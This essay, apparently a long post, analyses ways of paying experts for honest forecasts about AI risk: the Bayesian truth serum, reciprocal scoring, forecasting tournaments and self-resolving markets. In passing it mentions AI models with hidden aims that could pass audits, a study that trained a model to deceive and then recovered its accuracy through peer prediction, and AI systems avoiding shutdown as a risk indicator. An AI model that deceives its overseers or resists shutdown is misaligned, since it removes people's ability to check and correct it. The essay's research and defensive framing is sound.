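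A recent poll can also remove the incentive to answer honestly. If everyone has read that 30% of researchers answered "high" last month, they will all predict 30%, and honest answers will score zero. Suppose a few researchers who believe "high" now answer "low" to please their employers, and the share falls to 28%. "High" then scores −0.07 and "low" scores 0.03, so the scheme penalises those who still honestly answer "high". An organiser would do better to ask about something that no poll has covered, such as a model released last week.

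Prelec also assumes that respondents care only about their score. That is doubtful for many AI experts, including those whose answers would set developers' insurance fees under Trout's proposal.

The last major assumption is that the sample is very large. One answer out of two hundred moves the actual share by half a percentage point, but one out of ten moves it by ten points, so an expert on a small panel can noticeably affect her own score. Witkowski and Parkes published a version in 2012 that works with three or more respondents and two possible answers. Radanovic and Faltings extended it to more than two answers in 2013.

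BTS also cannot take a probability as an answer, so an organiser has to divide probabilities into ranges. The formula ignores the order of the ranges, so it can reward two ranges and penalise one that lies between them. Lehmann describes a 2019 survey of energy experts by Zhou and co-authors that offered seven ranges for price changes. Experts who expected oil prices in Australia to rise by 11% to 25%, or by more than 50%, would have received a high score, while those who expected a rise of 26% to 50% would have received a negative one. A survey that asked for the risk of an AI catastrophe in ranges could reward 1% and 30% while penalising 10%. Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting another group's forecast, can use probabilities directly.

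### Simpler versions

Aurélien Baillon's Bayesian market replaces Prelec's two questions with one decision. Each respondent can buy or sell a contract that pays $1 times the share of respondents who buy. Suppose the organiser sets the price at 28 cents. Helen expects 34% of the others to share her view and buy, so she buys. Ivan expects 22%, so he sells. The organiser learns each person's belief from their choice. If everyone makes the same choice, no trade takes place, so agreeing on one answer earns nothing. However, this only works if the price is between 22 and 34 cents, and an organiser who knows little about the experts' beliefs could easily set it outside that range.

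Another version, choice matching, adds a second question whose answer can be checked. The ministry might ask whether a model has hidden aims and how likely an outside audit is to report deception by June. Each respondent's pay depends partly on how accurately she predicts the audit and partly on how accurately the others who gave her answer about hidden aims predict it. A respondent who believes the model has hidden aims should expect others who share that belief to predict the audit well, so she has a reason to answer honestly.

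This fails if respondents disagree about how the two questions are related. Zawojska and Krawczyk (2022) paired Warsaw residents' willingness to pay for solar panels with their support for planting trees. Only 54% of respondents thought the two went together, and 25% thought people who wanted one would want less of the other. AI experts could disagree in the same way, because a model that hides its aims well might also pass the audit.

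### Coordinated answers under the truth serum

BTS also has uninformative equilibria. If everyone answers "low risk" and predicts that everyone else will, the actual and predicted shares match and each respondent scores zero. The formula doesn't define a score for an answer that nobody predicted and almost nobody chose, so the organiser has to set one. Nobody gains by deviating unless the organiser rewards lone dissenters.

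Still, respondents have less to gain by coordinating than the two auditors did. Because total BTS scores always average zero, no arrangement among all the respondents can raise their average score above what honesty gives them. *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities* (Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, 2019) also shows that only two kinds of equilibrium leave anyone who deviates alone strictly worse off: one where everyone is honest, and one where everyone swaps the labels in the same way, so that "high" means "low" and vice versa. Researchers are unlikely to swap labels by accident, but if they did, comparing their answers could not reveal it.

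A smaller group can profit at the others' expense. Suppose 20% of the 200 researchers would honestly answer "high". Twenty who believe "low" secretly agree to answer "high" and to predict that 30% will do so. The actual share rises to 30%, while everyone else still predicts 20%. Each conspirator earns about 0.36, and each researcher who honestly answers "low" loses about 0.15. The ministry now thinks that 60 researchers are worried about the model, when only 40 are. A campaign group or an employer could organise this with a single email.

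### What the experiments found

Weaver and Prelec tested the scheme by asking people which names and terms they recognised. A third of the items did not exist, so anyone who claimed to recognise one was lying, careless or mistaken.

In the first experiment, 133 people at two universities saw 72 items. The truth-serum group heard that an MIT professor had invented a scoring method that rewards honesty, and that the top third of scorers would receive $25 each. In the comparison group, a random third received $25 each. Some people in each group could also earn 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to exaggerate.

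In the second experiment, 117 students saw 60 items online. The truth-serum group earned $1.50 per unit of information score and saw, after each item, how much each of the two possible answers would earn. The comparison group received a flat fee, and the bonus for claiming to recognise an item rose to 25 cents.

| Payment | Invented items claimed, first experiment | Invented items claimed, second experiment |
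|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 20% | 24% |
| Comparison group with bonus | 42% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 14% | 13% |
| Truth serum with bonus | 14% | 16% |

The truth serum almost eliminated the effect of the bonus. People still claimed to recognise real items nearly as often, 54% to 57% of the time with the truth serum and 58% without it. In the second experiment, people with both the truth serum and the bonus claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on, presumably because they saw that exaggerating lost them money. Weaver and Prelec also found that the scores behaved much the same with about ten respondents as with more than thirty, which suggests that the proof's assumption of a very large sample may matter less in practice.

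In another experiment, which Lehmann summarises, Weaver and Prelec asked people how much of their earnings they would donate. Those who really gave money away donated 44%. Those asked hypothetically said 77% without the truth serum and 47% with it. Barrage and Lee (2010) found a weaker effect. In their experiment, 40% of students voted for a real donation, 81% for a hypothetical one, and 66% for a hypothetical one when the truth serum was used. The improvement appeared only among women and people with little experience of such studies.

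Lehmann argues that most of these experiments do not test the formula. Participants read that honest answers would earn them the most and usually had no way to check this, so the assurance alone could explain their behaviour. He calls this the intimidation method and compares it to telling people that they are attached to a lie detector. Prelec's own slides use the word "intimidation" for the assurance that he and two co-authors gave psychologists in a 2012 survey about questionable research practices.

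Frank, Cebrian and colleagues provide good evidence for this criticism in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*. According to Lehmann, they asked people to flip coins and roll dice and paid them more for reporting heads or high numbers. Participants cheated less when told that the truth serum rewarded honesty, but showing them their scores after each report added little. Everyone already knows how often coins land heads, and one person's flip reveals nothing about anyone else's. The formula therefore gives people no reason to be honest about a coin, so the assurance must have caused most of the reduction in cheating.

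Weaver and Prelec's third experiment comes closer to testing the formula. Twenty-seven people received payments based on truth-serum scores, but the instructions mentioned neither honesty nor how the payments worked. They claimed 19% of the invented items, compared with 24% in the second experiment's comparison group and 13% among those who were told that honesty pays. They also claimed fewer as the survey went on. This suggests that people can learn to be honest from the payments alone, but the group was very small and had 60 rounds of feedback, which an expert who answers one question about AI would not get.

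Relying on the assurance that accuracy pays is risky with AI experts. Danz and colleagues found that giving people this assurance works better than showing them the numbers, but under their scoring rule it was true whatever anyone else did. Under BTS it is true only if the other respondents are honest and share a prior, which no organiser can guarantee. Many AI researchers could work this out, and some might then stop trusting the survey.

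Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2022) ran a more convincing test, using a variant of the Bayesian market and explaining the payments in full. Participants guessed which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the true one. Before guessing, they could do an extra task to draw a marble from the true box. People paid through the market did the extra task more often than people paid a fixed fee, but less often than people paid for guessing correctly. Drawing a marble improved their guesses. The scheme therefore encouraged people to gather information even though their pay did not depend on the right answer. Gathering evidence about an AI model takes far more work, but such a scheme would be worth paying for if it had this effect on experts.

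Overall, Lehmann judges the evidence on these schemes "limited and generally weak" and advises against using them in policy for now. That seems right for using BTS to produce a single figure for a government to act on. The case for BTS is stronger as a cheap addition to a survey that would otherwise be unpaid, because the worst result with human respondents came from a different scheme, in a game that made collusion easy.

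In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) also apply peer prediction to AI models' answers. They reward a model when its answer helps a second, often much smaller, model predict a third model's answer. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to deceive, then used these rewards to recover most of the accuracy it had lost, with a predictor about one-sixtieth its size. Small models that judged the answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked at size ratios above 100. Their proofs do not cover models that collude.

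### Honest answers can still be wrong

In Weaver and Prelec's second experiment, 54% of the truth-serum group claimed to recognise "interjunction", an invented term that resembles "interjection", and 43% claimed to know the nonexistent film *Sister Act 3: Soul Remedy*. These rates were about the same without the truth serum, so most of these people were probably sincere but mistaken.

BTS can at best reveal what experts believe. If many researchers rely on the same faulty safety test, their honest answers will share its error. BTS also cannot make anyone better calibrated, because it never compares answers with outcomes. An overconfident researcher can score well for years if enough of her colleagues are overconfident in the same way.

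### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed using the same two questions to identify the correct answer as well as to elicit honest ones. Their rule selects the answer that is more popular than respondents predicted, even if most respondents chose another. They illustrate the rule with a survey about American state capitals.

| Statement | Agreed | Predicted to agree | Surprisingly popular answer |
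|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania | 67% | 77% | No |
| Columbia is the capital of South Carolina | 64% | 59% | Yes |

The rule is right both times, while the majority is wrong about Philadelphia. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others will guess Philadelphia, the largest city. People who believe it is Philadelphia have less reason to expect disagreement, so the group as a whole underestimates how many people will answer "no". Giving more weight to confident respondents would not have helped, because both sides were equally confident.

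In the 2017 study, the rule was correct more often than majority or confidence-weighted voting across several subjects. When people guessed the prices of modern artworks, they tended to guess too low and majority voting made this worse, but the surprisingly popular answer removed the bias. Lehmann objects that these were weak comparisons, since serious forecasters don't combine their predictions by majority vote, and that many participants did little better than chance. Wilkening and co-authors (2022) reproduced the original results, but in their own new study the rule did not significantly beat either kind of vote. In Palley and Soll's (2019) four studies of related methods, the gains shrank as the tasks became more realistic. For basketball results, the methods' error was only about 1% lower than that of a simple average.

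With AI experts, the rule could easily mistake an underestimated opinion for a correct one. If 30% answer "high risk" and the group predicted 20%, the rule selects "high risk", although 70% disagree. This would make sense if the worried researchers had seen evidence that they knew the rest had missed, like the people who know about Harrisburg. But the same numbers could arise because worried researchers rarely speak up at work, or because a recent book has persuaded some researchers that the risk is high. Prelec's theorem guarantees that the rule identifies the right answer only if the true distribution of opinions is enough to settle the question. In Helen and Ivan's case, a surprisingly large share of "high" answers shows that the evidence is worrying, but a harmless model can also produce worrying evidence.

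Prelec has applied the same reasoning to a survey of about 2,000 philosophers. From the gap between actual and predicted answers, he calculates an "odds ratio on truth" of 2.56 in favour of objectivists over subjectivists, and 1.29 in favour of those who reject physicalism over those who accept it. Nobody can check these numbers, and few philosophers are likely to change their minds because of them. A ministry that used the rule to decide whether an AI model has hidden aims would also get an answer that nobody could check and that would probably change few minds.

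## Can experts be scored on predicting what other experts will say?

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a scheme that, unlike the Bayesian truth serum, accepts probabilities as answers. The organiser recruits forecasters with good records, divides them into two groups that cannot talk to each other, and asks both the same question. Each forecaster earns more the closer her answer is to the other group's median. The organiser can pay everyone as soon as the survey closes, even if the question is about 2100.

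Karger and colleagues designed the scheme mainly for policy questions. Suppose a ministry wants to know whether a licensing law would make an AI disaster less likely. It asks experts for the probability of a disaster as things stand, and for the probability if the law took effect immediately and nothing else changed. The difference is the law's estimated effect. At most one of the two probabilities can be checked against what happens, because the law either takes effect or it doesn't.

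The wording "took effect at once" matters. If the ministry asked only for the probability of disaster "if the law passes", a forecaster might reason that governments pass such laws when AI already looks dangerous. She could then give a higher probability with the law than without it, even if she was sure the law would help.

### Why forecasters might aim at the truth

Suppose Laura believes that the probability of a disaster is 10% but expects the other group's median to be 4%. If she is paid $1,000 minus $1,000 times the squared gap between her answer and that median, she expects to earn the most by reporting 4%, though reporting 10% would cost her only $3.60. Her honest answer earns her the most only if she expects the other group to agree with her.

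If an expert believes that the members of another group are careful and have access to the same evidence, her best estimate of the truth may well also be her best guess at their estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

Other answers can be stable too. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same number for deaths from pandemics in the next century. They can answer zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If everyone answers zero, nobody gains by working harder alone. But if the forecasters know that one of them always does the serious modelling, the others can win only by doing it too.

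This solution assumes that everyone who does the work will reach the same answer. That is optimistic even for pandemic deaths. People have worked hard for years to estimate the risk of extinction from AI and have reached very different answers.

### The pull of what everyone has read

Karger and colleagues also give a more general model, in which a forecaster reports f to maximise

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − cost of effort.

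Here θ is the true value, f̄ is the average of everyone's reports, α measures how much the forecaster cares about being right, and π is the size of the prize for matching the others. Her best report is an average of what she thinks is true, weighted by α, and what she expects others to say, weighted by π. In the model, each forecaster finds her own evidence, which is imperfect but unbiased, and before seeing it she considers every possible value equally likely. Her evidence therefore gives her best guess of both the truth and the others' average, so she reports it honestly, and a larger prize only increases her effort.

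Real forecasters seldom start with such open minds. Suppose they have all read a report that predicts 40 serious AI accidents next year. Laura's own research suggests 100. She trusts the two sources equally, so her honest estimate is 70. She expects the others' research to average 70 as well, so their honest estimates, halfway between 40 and 70, should average 55. To match them, she should report 55. But the others can reason the same way, so she should expect their reports to average 47.5. Repeating this reasoning lowers the average to 43.75 and eventually to 40.

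| How much the forecasters care about the prize | Laura's report once everyone has reasoned this way |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 70 |
| As much as about the truth | 60 |
| Nine times as much as about the truth | 45 |
| Only about the prize | 40 |

In the last row, all the forecasters repeat the number they had read before they started, and the organiser learns nothing from their research. Karger and colleagues cite a similar 2014 result by Waggoner and Chen, that paying two people for the closeness of their answers elicits what they know in common. A larger prize therefore encourages forecasters to do research but discourages them from reporting anything the other group may not have found. In AI forecasting, a much-quoted survey could easily have the same effect as the report that predicts 40 accidents.

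Karger and colleagues recognise the problem of private information and suggest large teams whose members share what they find. If each of the 50 people in the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, such as one in a foreign language, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But large teams do not solve the problem when an employee has seen a confidential safety test. She can be fairly sure that nobody in the other team has seen it, so the scheme rewards her for ignoring what may be the most important evidence anyone has.

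Forecasters might also cheat by agreeing on answers with a friend on the other team. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping the teams anonymous, or using more than two teams and comparing each forecaster with several of them. They also suggest discouraging laziness with prizes for written explanations that outside judges find rigorous and original.

### The two studies

The first study compared ways of paying people for forecasts that could soon be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants predicted ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. One group competed for $100 prizes for the most accurate forecasts. Another competed for the same prizes by trying to match the forecasts of 17 superforecasters, people with top forecasting records. A control group could win the prizes in a random draw.

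| What the prizes rewarded | People | Error of the central estimate | Error of the full range | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random draw) | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Accuracy (superforecasters) | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

The errors are medians on a scale where zero is the control group's average and lower is better. For central estimates, paying people to match the panel worked as well as paying them for accuracy, and both beat the random draw. For the full range, from a low estimate to a high one, paying for accuracy worked slightly better.

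This is good evidence that people will work as hard to match a trusted panel as to match reality. It is much weaker evidence for reciprocal scoring, because only one group was predicting the other. The superforecasters were competing on accuracy, which tied the participants' target to real outcomes. The instructions also told participants that superforecasters were very accurate and that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. For a question about 2100, there is no outcome yet to score either group against, and the organiser cannot truthfully promise that the other group will be right.

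In the second study, each of two teams had only the other team's forecasts as a target. In August 2020, 22 forecasters with excellent records spent two weeks predicting American deaths from COVID-19, both as things stood and under each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. They worked alone for the first four days and then shared research within their teams. The two teams ranked the policies' effects on deaths in 2020 very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement). Together they judged a three-week stay-at-home order the most effective single policy and a $20 billion vaccine prize the least effective.

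The forecasts of total deaths can be checked, and they were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, against just under 379,000 reported deaths. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and the forecasters typically gave a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but the count had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. Forecasters who read the same models and news reports can make the same mistake, and reciprocal scoring gives them full marks if they all make it.

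Later research supports some of the policy ranking, such as the low rankings of contact tracing and bans on gatherings of more than 50 people. Several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, although Karger and colleagues point out that the order in their question was stricter than many issued in the United States.

The forecasters also answered an anonymous survey about their honesty. Of the 19 who completed it, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes departed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. The most common reason, given by seven people, was that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's "even if it was objectively inaccurate". Shared information therefore influenced reports even among people whom Karger and colleagues had chosen for their commitment to accuracy. The effect was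 small, but the sample was also small, and people who had altered their answers may have been reluctant to admit it.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risks because feedback comes so slowly. They propose supplementing the usual accuracy scores with "intersubjective" measures of how well people predict one another's judgements. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger is research director, tried this on a large scale in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

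From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats. They answered first alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's work. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* lists several ways they could earn money. They could忽 earn rewards for correctly forecasting intermediate events, such as a small pandemic or a limited nuclear exchange, for predicting other participants' answers, and for writing arguments that persuaded other participants.

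None of these payments rewarded participants for honestly reporting their own probability of extinction by 2100. Astral Codex Ten points out that the organisers mostly relied on people with good records to be honest about that number when they had no incentive either way.

| Event by 2100 | Median specialist | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |
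| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.4% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, specialists' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was more than seven times the superforecasters'. AI was also where the two groups were furthest apart in percentage points. Few people, even among the most active, changed their minds after four months of discussion, although they could earn money for persuading others.

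Some of the gap comes from who took part. About 42% of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on extinction risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Specialists as a whole may be less worried than those who volunteer for a tournament on extinction risk. Of the specialists who took part, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so many teams probably had few specialists left to argue with.

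Participants who commented on the announcement also blamed the format. They had argued in written threads with about a dozen people, most of them under anonymous usernames. One recalled that he often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten his own reasoning by the time it came. Another wished he could have arranged calls to find the causes of disagreements.

### Why better arguments did not help

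The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. Karger described the results in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). The worried group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the project and, in Karger's view, came to understand each other's arguments well, but their estimates hardly changed.

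The institute also looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would bring the groups together. The best one would close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap, on average. For example, both groups would worry more if independent testers concluded that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. That conclusion would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they thought there was only about a 1% chance of testers reaching it by 2030, so they did not expect to change their minds.

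The two groups agreed on more than their estimates of the risk by 2100 suggest. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with the worried group putting the chance at 88% and the sceptics at 90%. When asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how soon AI will become dangerous. Karger thinks they also disagree about how fragile the world is, since participants in the 2022 tournament who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war too.

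The most and least worried participants in the 2022 tournament gave similar answers to most questions about the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found that the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate on such questions. This limits what paying forecasters by outcome can achieve, because if two groups make the same forecasts for 2030, rewarding accuracy in 2030 cannot show which group is right about 2100.

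### Whose belief does a prediction about peers reveal?

Suppose Laura belongs to the worried group and puts the probability at 25%. She should report 0.1% if an organiser pays her to match the sceptics' median, and 25% if the target is her own group's median. The organiser's choice of target largely determines her answer, which shows how well she knows the target group but reveals nothing about her own belief.

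Mixing the camps at random does not solve the problem. Suppose each group has eleven members, some of whom put the probability of extinction from AI at 25% and the rest, the sceptics, at 0.1%. The group's median is 0.1% if six members are sceptics and 25% if only five are. A forecaster who thinks these two medians equally likely minimises the expected squared penalty by reporting about 13%, which nobody in the group believes. Reciprocal scoring works best when the two groups would broadly agree anyway, which was roughly true of COVID-19 policies and is clearly not true of extinction from AI.

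The 2022 tournament avoided this confusion by asking participants for both their own estimates and their predictions of other people's. The institute found that the participants who best predicted their peers' estimates gave lower estimates of every risk. One explanation is that people who are good at predicting others' estimates are also good at judging risk, in which case the lower estimates deserve more weight.

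But people tend to assume that others think as they do, as the students with the "Repent" sign did. If participants did this too, those with views near the middle of the group would predict the others best, whether or not their views were accurate. The middle was low because superforecasters made up nearly half of the participants and most of them gave low estimates. The finding is therefore weak evidence about the risks themselves, at least until someone shows that people who predict their peers well are also more accurate about distant events.

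The survey itself can also cause errors that participants share. In a separate poll of the public, the institute found that estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when it asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when it asked for percentages. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be weaker among experts and superforecasters, but had no data on them. If the format shifts both groups' answers in the same direction, a forecaster earns the most by predicting the shifted answers.

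### A forecast of votes that became a forecast of AI

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveying AI experts in waves so that it can later check their forecasts. Members of the public answer some of the same questions. In one question, the institute used three and a half pages to describe slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, then asked what share of the panellists would, in 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. On average, the experts predicted that 23% would choose "rapid".

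The institute's report first presented the experts' estimate as a 23% chance of rapid progress. According to a footnote, however, the experts had estimated the probability that panellists would choose "rapid". The institute corrected the wording after outside readers pointed out the mistake. The two probabilities can be far apart even if every expert reasons perfectly.

Suppose Kenji believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. He expects 90% of panellists to say "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to say so if it doesn't, because some people are easily impressed. The average share he expects is

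0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36.1%.

The institute scores this question by squared error, so Kenji's best answer is 36%, which gives him an expected loss of 0.087. Answering with his real belief of 23% would raise that loss to 0.104. With the same belief about AI, his best answer would be 20% if the institute instead used absolute error, which doesn't square the distance, because he thinks there is a 77% chance that the share will be exactly 20%.

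An analyst who sees only the expert's answer has to reason backwards from it, and the result depends on how reliable the expert thinks the panel is.

| Expected share saying "rapid" if progress is rapid | Expected share saying "rapid" if it is not | Belief in rapid progress behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |

Some respondents probably didn't do this calculation. At least one, a superforecaster, said afterwards that he had misread the question and given his own probability. The 23% average therefore combines answers to at least two different questions, in unknown proportions.

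Karger and his colleagues asked about votes because the institute can score those forecasts. In 2030, people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count how many panellists said it was. Karger also gave the example of Bob, a stubborn expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens. If the question is about the panel, Bob has to predict what his colleagues will conclude, and he is rewarded for getting it right. Karger added that the mistake had little effect on the report's main findings, because each rests on several pieces of evidence.

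The first reason is good, but the second is less convincing because Bob's single number reflects both his view of AI and his view of his colleagues. An expert may answer 50% because he thinks that rapid progress is as likely as not and that the panel will unanimously recognise it if it happens, or because he thinks the panellists will vote at random.

The critic who worked through the problem proposed asking experts for both their own probability of rapid progress and a prediction about the panel, which the institute can score. Kenji would answer 23% and 36%, and the gap would show that he expects some panellists to call progress rapid when it isn't. The institute still couldn't reward him for the 23%, so that number would depend on his honesty, as the extinction estimates did in 2022.

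One version of the proposal would narrow the gap by asking for the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer. Kenji would then answer 23% to both questions, because the 20% who might say "rapid" by mistake could not be the largest of three groups. This works only for experts who trust the majority of the panel to judge correctly whether progress is rapid.

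## Can a prediction market settle without an observed outcome?

Forecasters on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel must wait until 2030 to see how the panel votes. A self-resolving market needs no vote because it pays earlier traders according to the last trader's forecast. It can pay out as soon as enough people have taken part, even if nobody will ever know the answer. The most fully developed design is by Srinivasan and colleagues, including Karger, who also helped design reciprocal scoring.

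### How the market pays

Suppose a ministry wants the probability that a new AI model has a dangerous flaw, and opens the market at 50%.

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, reports a probability and leaves.
2. After each report, the market stops with a fixed probability, such as 1 in 26.
3. When it stops, the last few forecasters, say six, receive a flat fee.
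4. Everyone before them earns a reward for moving the forecast closer to the final one.

If a forecaster moves the estimate from p to q and the final report is r, her reward is

r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is how much she reduces the cross-entropy, which measures how badly a forecast predicts an event with probability r. Suppose Maya moves the estimate from 0.5 to 0.7 and the final report is 0.8. She earns 0.8 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.17. At $100 per unit, that is $16.7. An ordinary market that settled on the observed outcome would have paid her $33.6 for a "yes" and charged her $51.1 for a "no". Her $16.7 equals her expected payoff in that market if "yes" has a probability of 80%.

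The ministry can run the same scheme through Hanson's automated market maker. With the liquidity parameter b set to 100, Maya buys 84.7 yes contracts for $51.1. Each contract pays 80 cents instead of $1 or nothing, because the final forecast is 80%, so she collects $67.8 and again gains $16.7.

A stopping probability of 1 in 26 gives an average of 26 reports, of which about 20 earn a score. But the market has a 21% chance of stopping within the first six reports, in which case everyone gets the flat fee and the ministry learns little.

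### Why the last forecaster can stand in for the truth

Maya does best by reporting what she expects the final report to be. The market rewards honesty only if that expectation equals her own belief.

Suppose each forecaster runs a separate test that is right 70% of the time. Maya's test finds the flaw, so she puts the chance that the model has it at 70%. The next forecaster's test has a 58% chance of finding it too, which would raise the estimate to 84.5%, and a 42% chance of finding nothing, which would return it to 50%. The average of these estimates, weighted by their chances, is 70%. It stays at 70% however many forecasters follow, because new evidence does not, on average, move a well-formed belief up or down. After many tests, the final estimate will be close to 100% if the model has the flaw and close to 0% if it does not, so paying Maya according to that estimate is almost the same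 as paying her according to whether the flaw exists.

The argument assumes that Maya reports honestly and that later forecasters believe her. But a forecaster who lies can also mislead the person whose report determines his pay. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example that fits AI testing well. Nils runs a test that usually finds nothing, which lowers the estimate from 50% to 49%, but occasionally finds clear evidence of a flaw, which raises it to 99%. This time he finds nothing. The table shows what he can expect to earn, at $100 per unit, if he tells the truth and if he falsely claims to have found clear evidence. Every later forecaster runs a separate test that is right 80% of the time, except in the first row.

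| What determines Nils's pay | Honest report of 49% | False report of 99% |
|---|---|---|
| The next forecaster, who has almost no evidence | $0.02 | $64 |
| The third forecaster after him | $0.02 | $16 |
| The fourth forecaster after him | $0.02 | −$16 |
| The tenth forecaster after him | $0.02 | −$126 |
| The observed outcome | $0.02 | −$166 |

Nils profits from lying if the final forecaster comes soon after him, because she believes him and produces a confident forecast that matches his own. He stops profiting once enough independent evidence has corrected the lie. The organiser therefore pays a flat fee to the last few forecasters, because the final one has seen too little new evidence to check their reports. Nobody knows in advance who these forecasters will be. With six flat fees and a stopping probability of 1 in 26, each forecaster has a 79% chance of being scored, and so has a reason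 to report honestly.

According to the main theorem, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium if enough forecasters report between each scored report and the final one. Anyone who expects the others to be honest earns strictly less, on average, by lying. An organiser who does not know how finely the forecasters' evidence can vary is guaranteed only that nobody can gain more than a chosen small amount by lying.

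### When the experts have read the same papers

The theorem assumes that forecasters share a common prior and care only about their average winnings. Their evidence must be independent given the truth, as the results of separate tests of one model would be. Each must know something useful, and there must be enough forecasters.

The number of forecasters needed depends on how much their tests differ in accuracy. If every forecaster has a test that is right 80% of the time, the theorem's formula gives six. If the best test is right 95% of the time and the worst only 60%, it gives more than 400, because someone with an accurate test might lie and only a few forecasters with weak tests might report between that lie and the final report. These numbers are sure to be enough, though fewer may do in practice. Still, 400 is twice as many as the ministry's two hundred researchers, and each person counted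 must have separate evidence.

AI experts often have the same evidence. Suppose a test that is right 80% of the time finds that a model is flawed, and every forecaster has read the published result. The first forecaster correctly moves the estimate from 50% to 80%. The second should leave it there. If she mistakes the first forecast for separate evidence, she moves it to 94%, and a third who makes the same mistake moves it to 98%. In an ordinary market, which settles on whether the model is flawed, the second forecaster would lose $11.50 on average from her mistake. A self-resolving market settles on the final forecast instead, so it pays her about $16 if later readers of the result push that forecast close to 100%.

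Perfectly rational experts would know what evidence they had in common and count the paper once. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) raises the concern that this is a demanding assumption, since the experts must have a common prior over every piece of evidence anyone might hold and be able to do the calculations. It still describes the design as the clearest candidate so far for a related problem, paying people to judge how relevant one claim is to another.

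When experts keep disagreeing, their payments depend partly on who happens to report last. Suppose the forecast for an AI catastrophe stands at 5%, and Olga, one of the worried experts, moves it to the 25% she believes. If the last forecaster shares her view and reports 25%, she gains $22.5. If the last forecaster is a sceptic who reports 0.1%, she loses $23.5. Olga can do better by guessing which camp will report last than by reporting her own belief. Reciprocal scoring has the same problem when experts are divided.

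Risk aversion and the effort of research are both open questions for the theory. The theorem assumes that forecasters already have their evidence, but experts who must spend a week testing a model before they report may differ in effort as well as luck. Their evidence may then no longer be independent in the way the proof requires.

The rule that each person reports only once also needs enforcing. If anyone can join under any name, one person could raise the forecast to 90% and then use false accounts to repeat it in the next fifty reports. If the market stops with probability 1 in 26 after each report, there is an 86% chance that it stops during those fifty. Repeating a forecast costs nothing, and the last few accounts collect the flat fee. *Carroll Mechanisms* predicts that opening such a market to everyone would be hard. A ministry could check identities, but this would exclude informed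 people who want to stay anonymous.

### Does coordinated reporting earn nothing?

Schemes that pay for agreement often have a profitable uninformative equilibrium. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that their market also has uninformative equilibria, but show that almost nobody earns a reward in them. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody is rewarded because nobody improves on the previous forecast.

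The first forecaster is the exception. If everyone expects the final report to be 90% regardless of the evidence, the person who moves the estimate from 50% to 90% earns $36.8. A group could also share this sum by moving the estimate in steps.

| Movement of the forecast | Reward if the final report is 90% |
|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | $14.2 |
| 60% to 70% | $11.0 |
| 70% to 80% | $8.0 |
| 80% to 90% | $3.7 |

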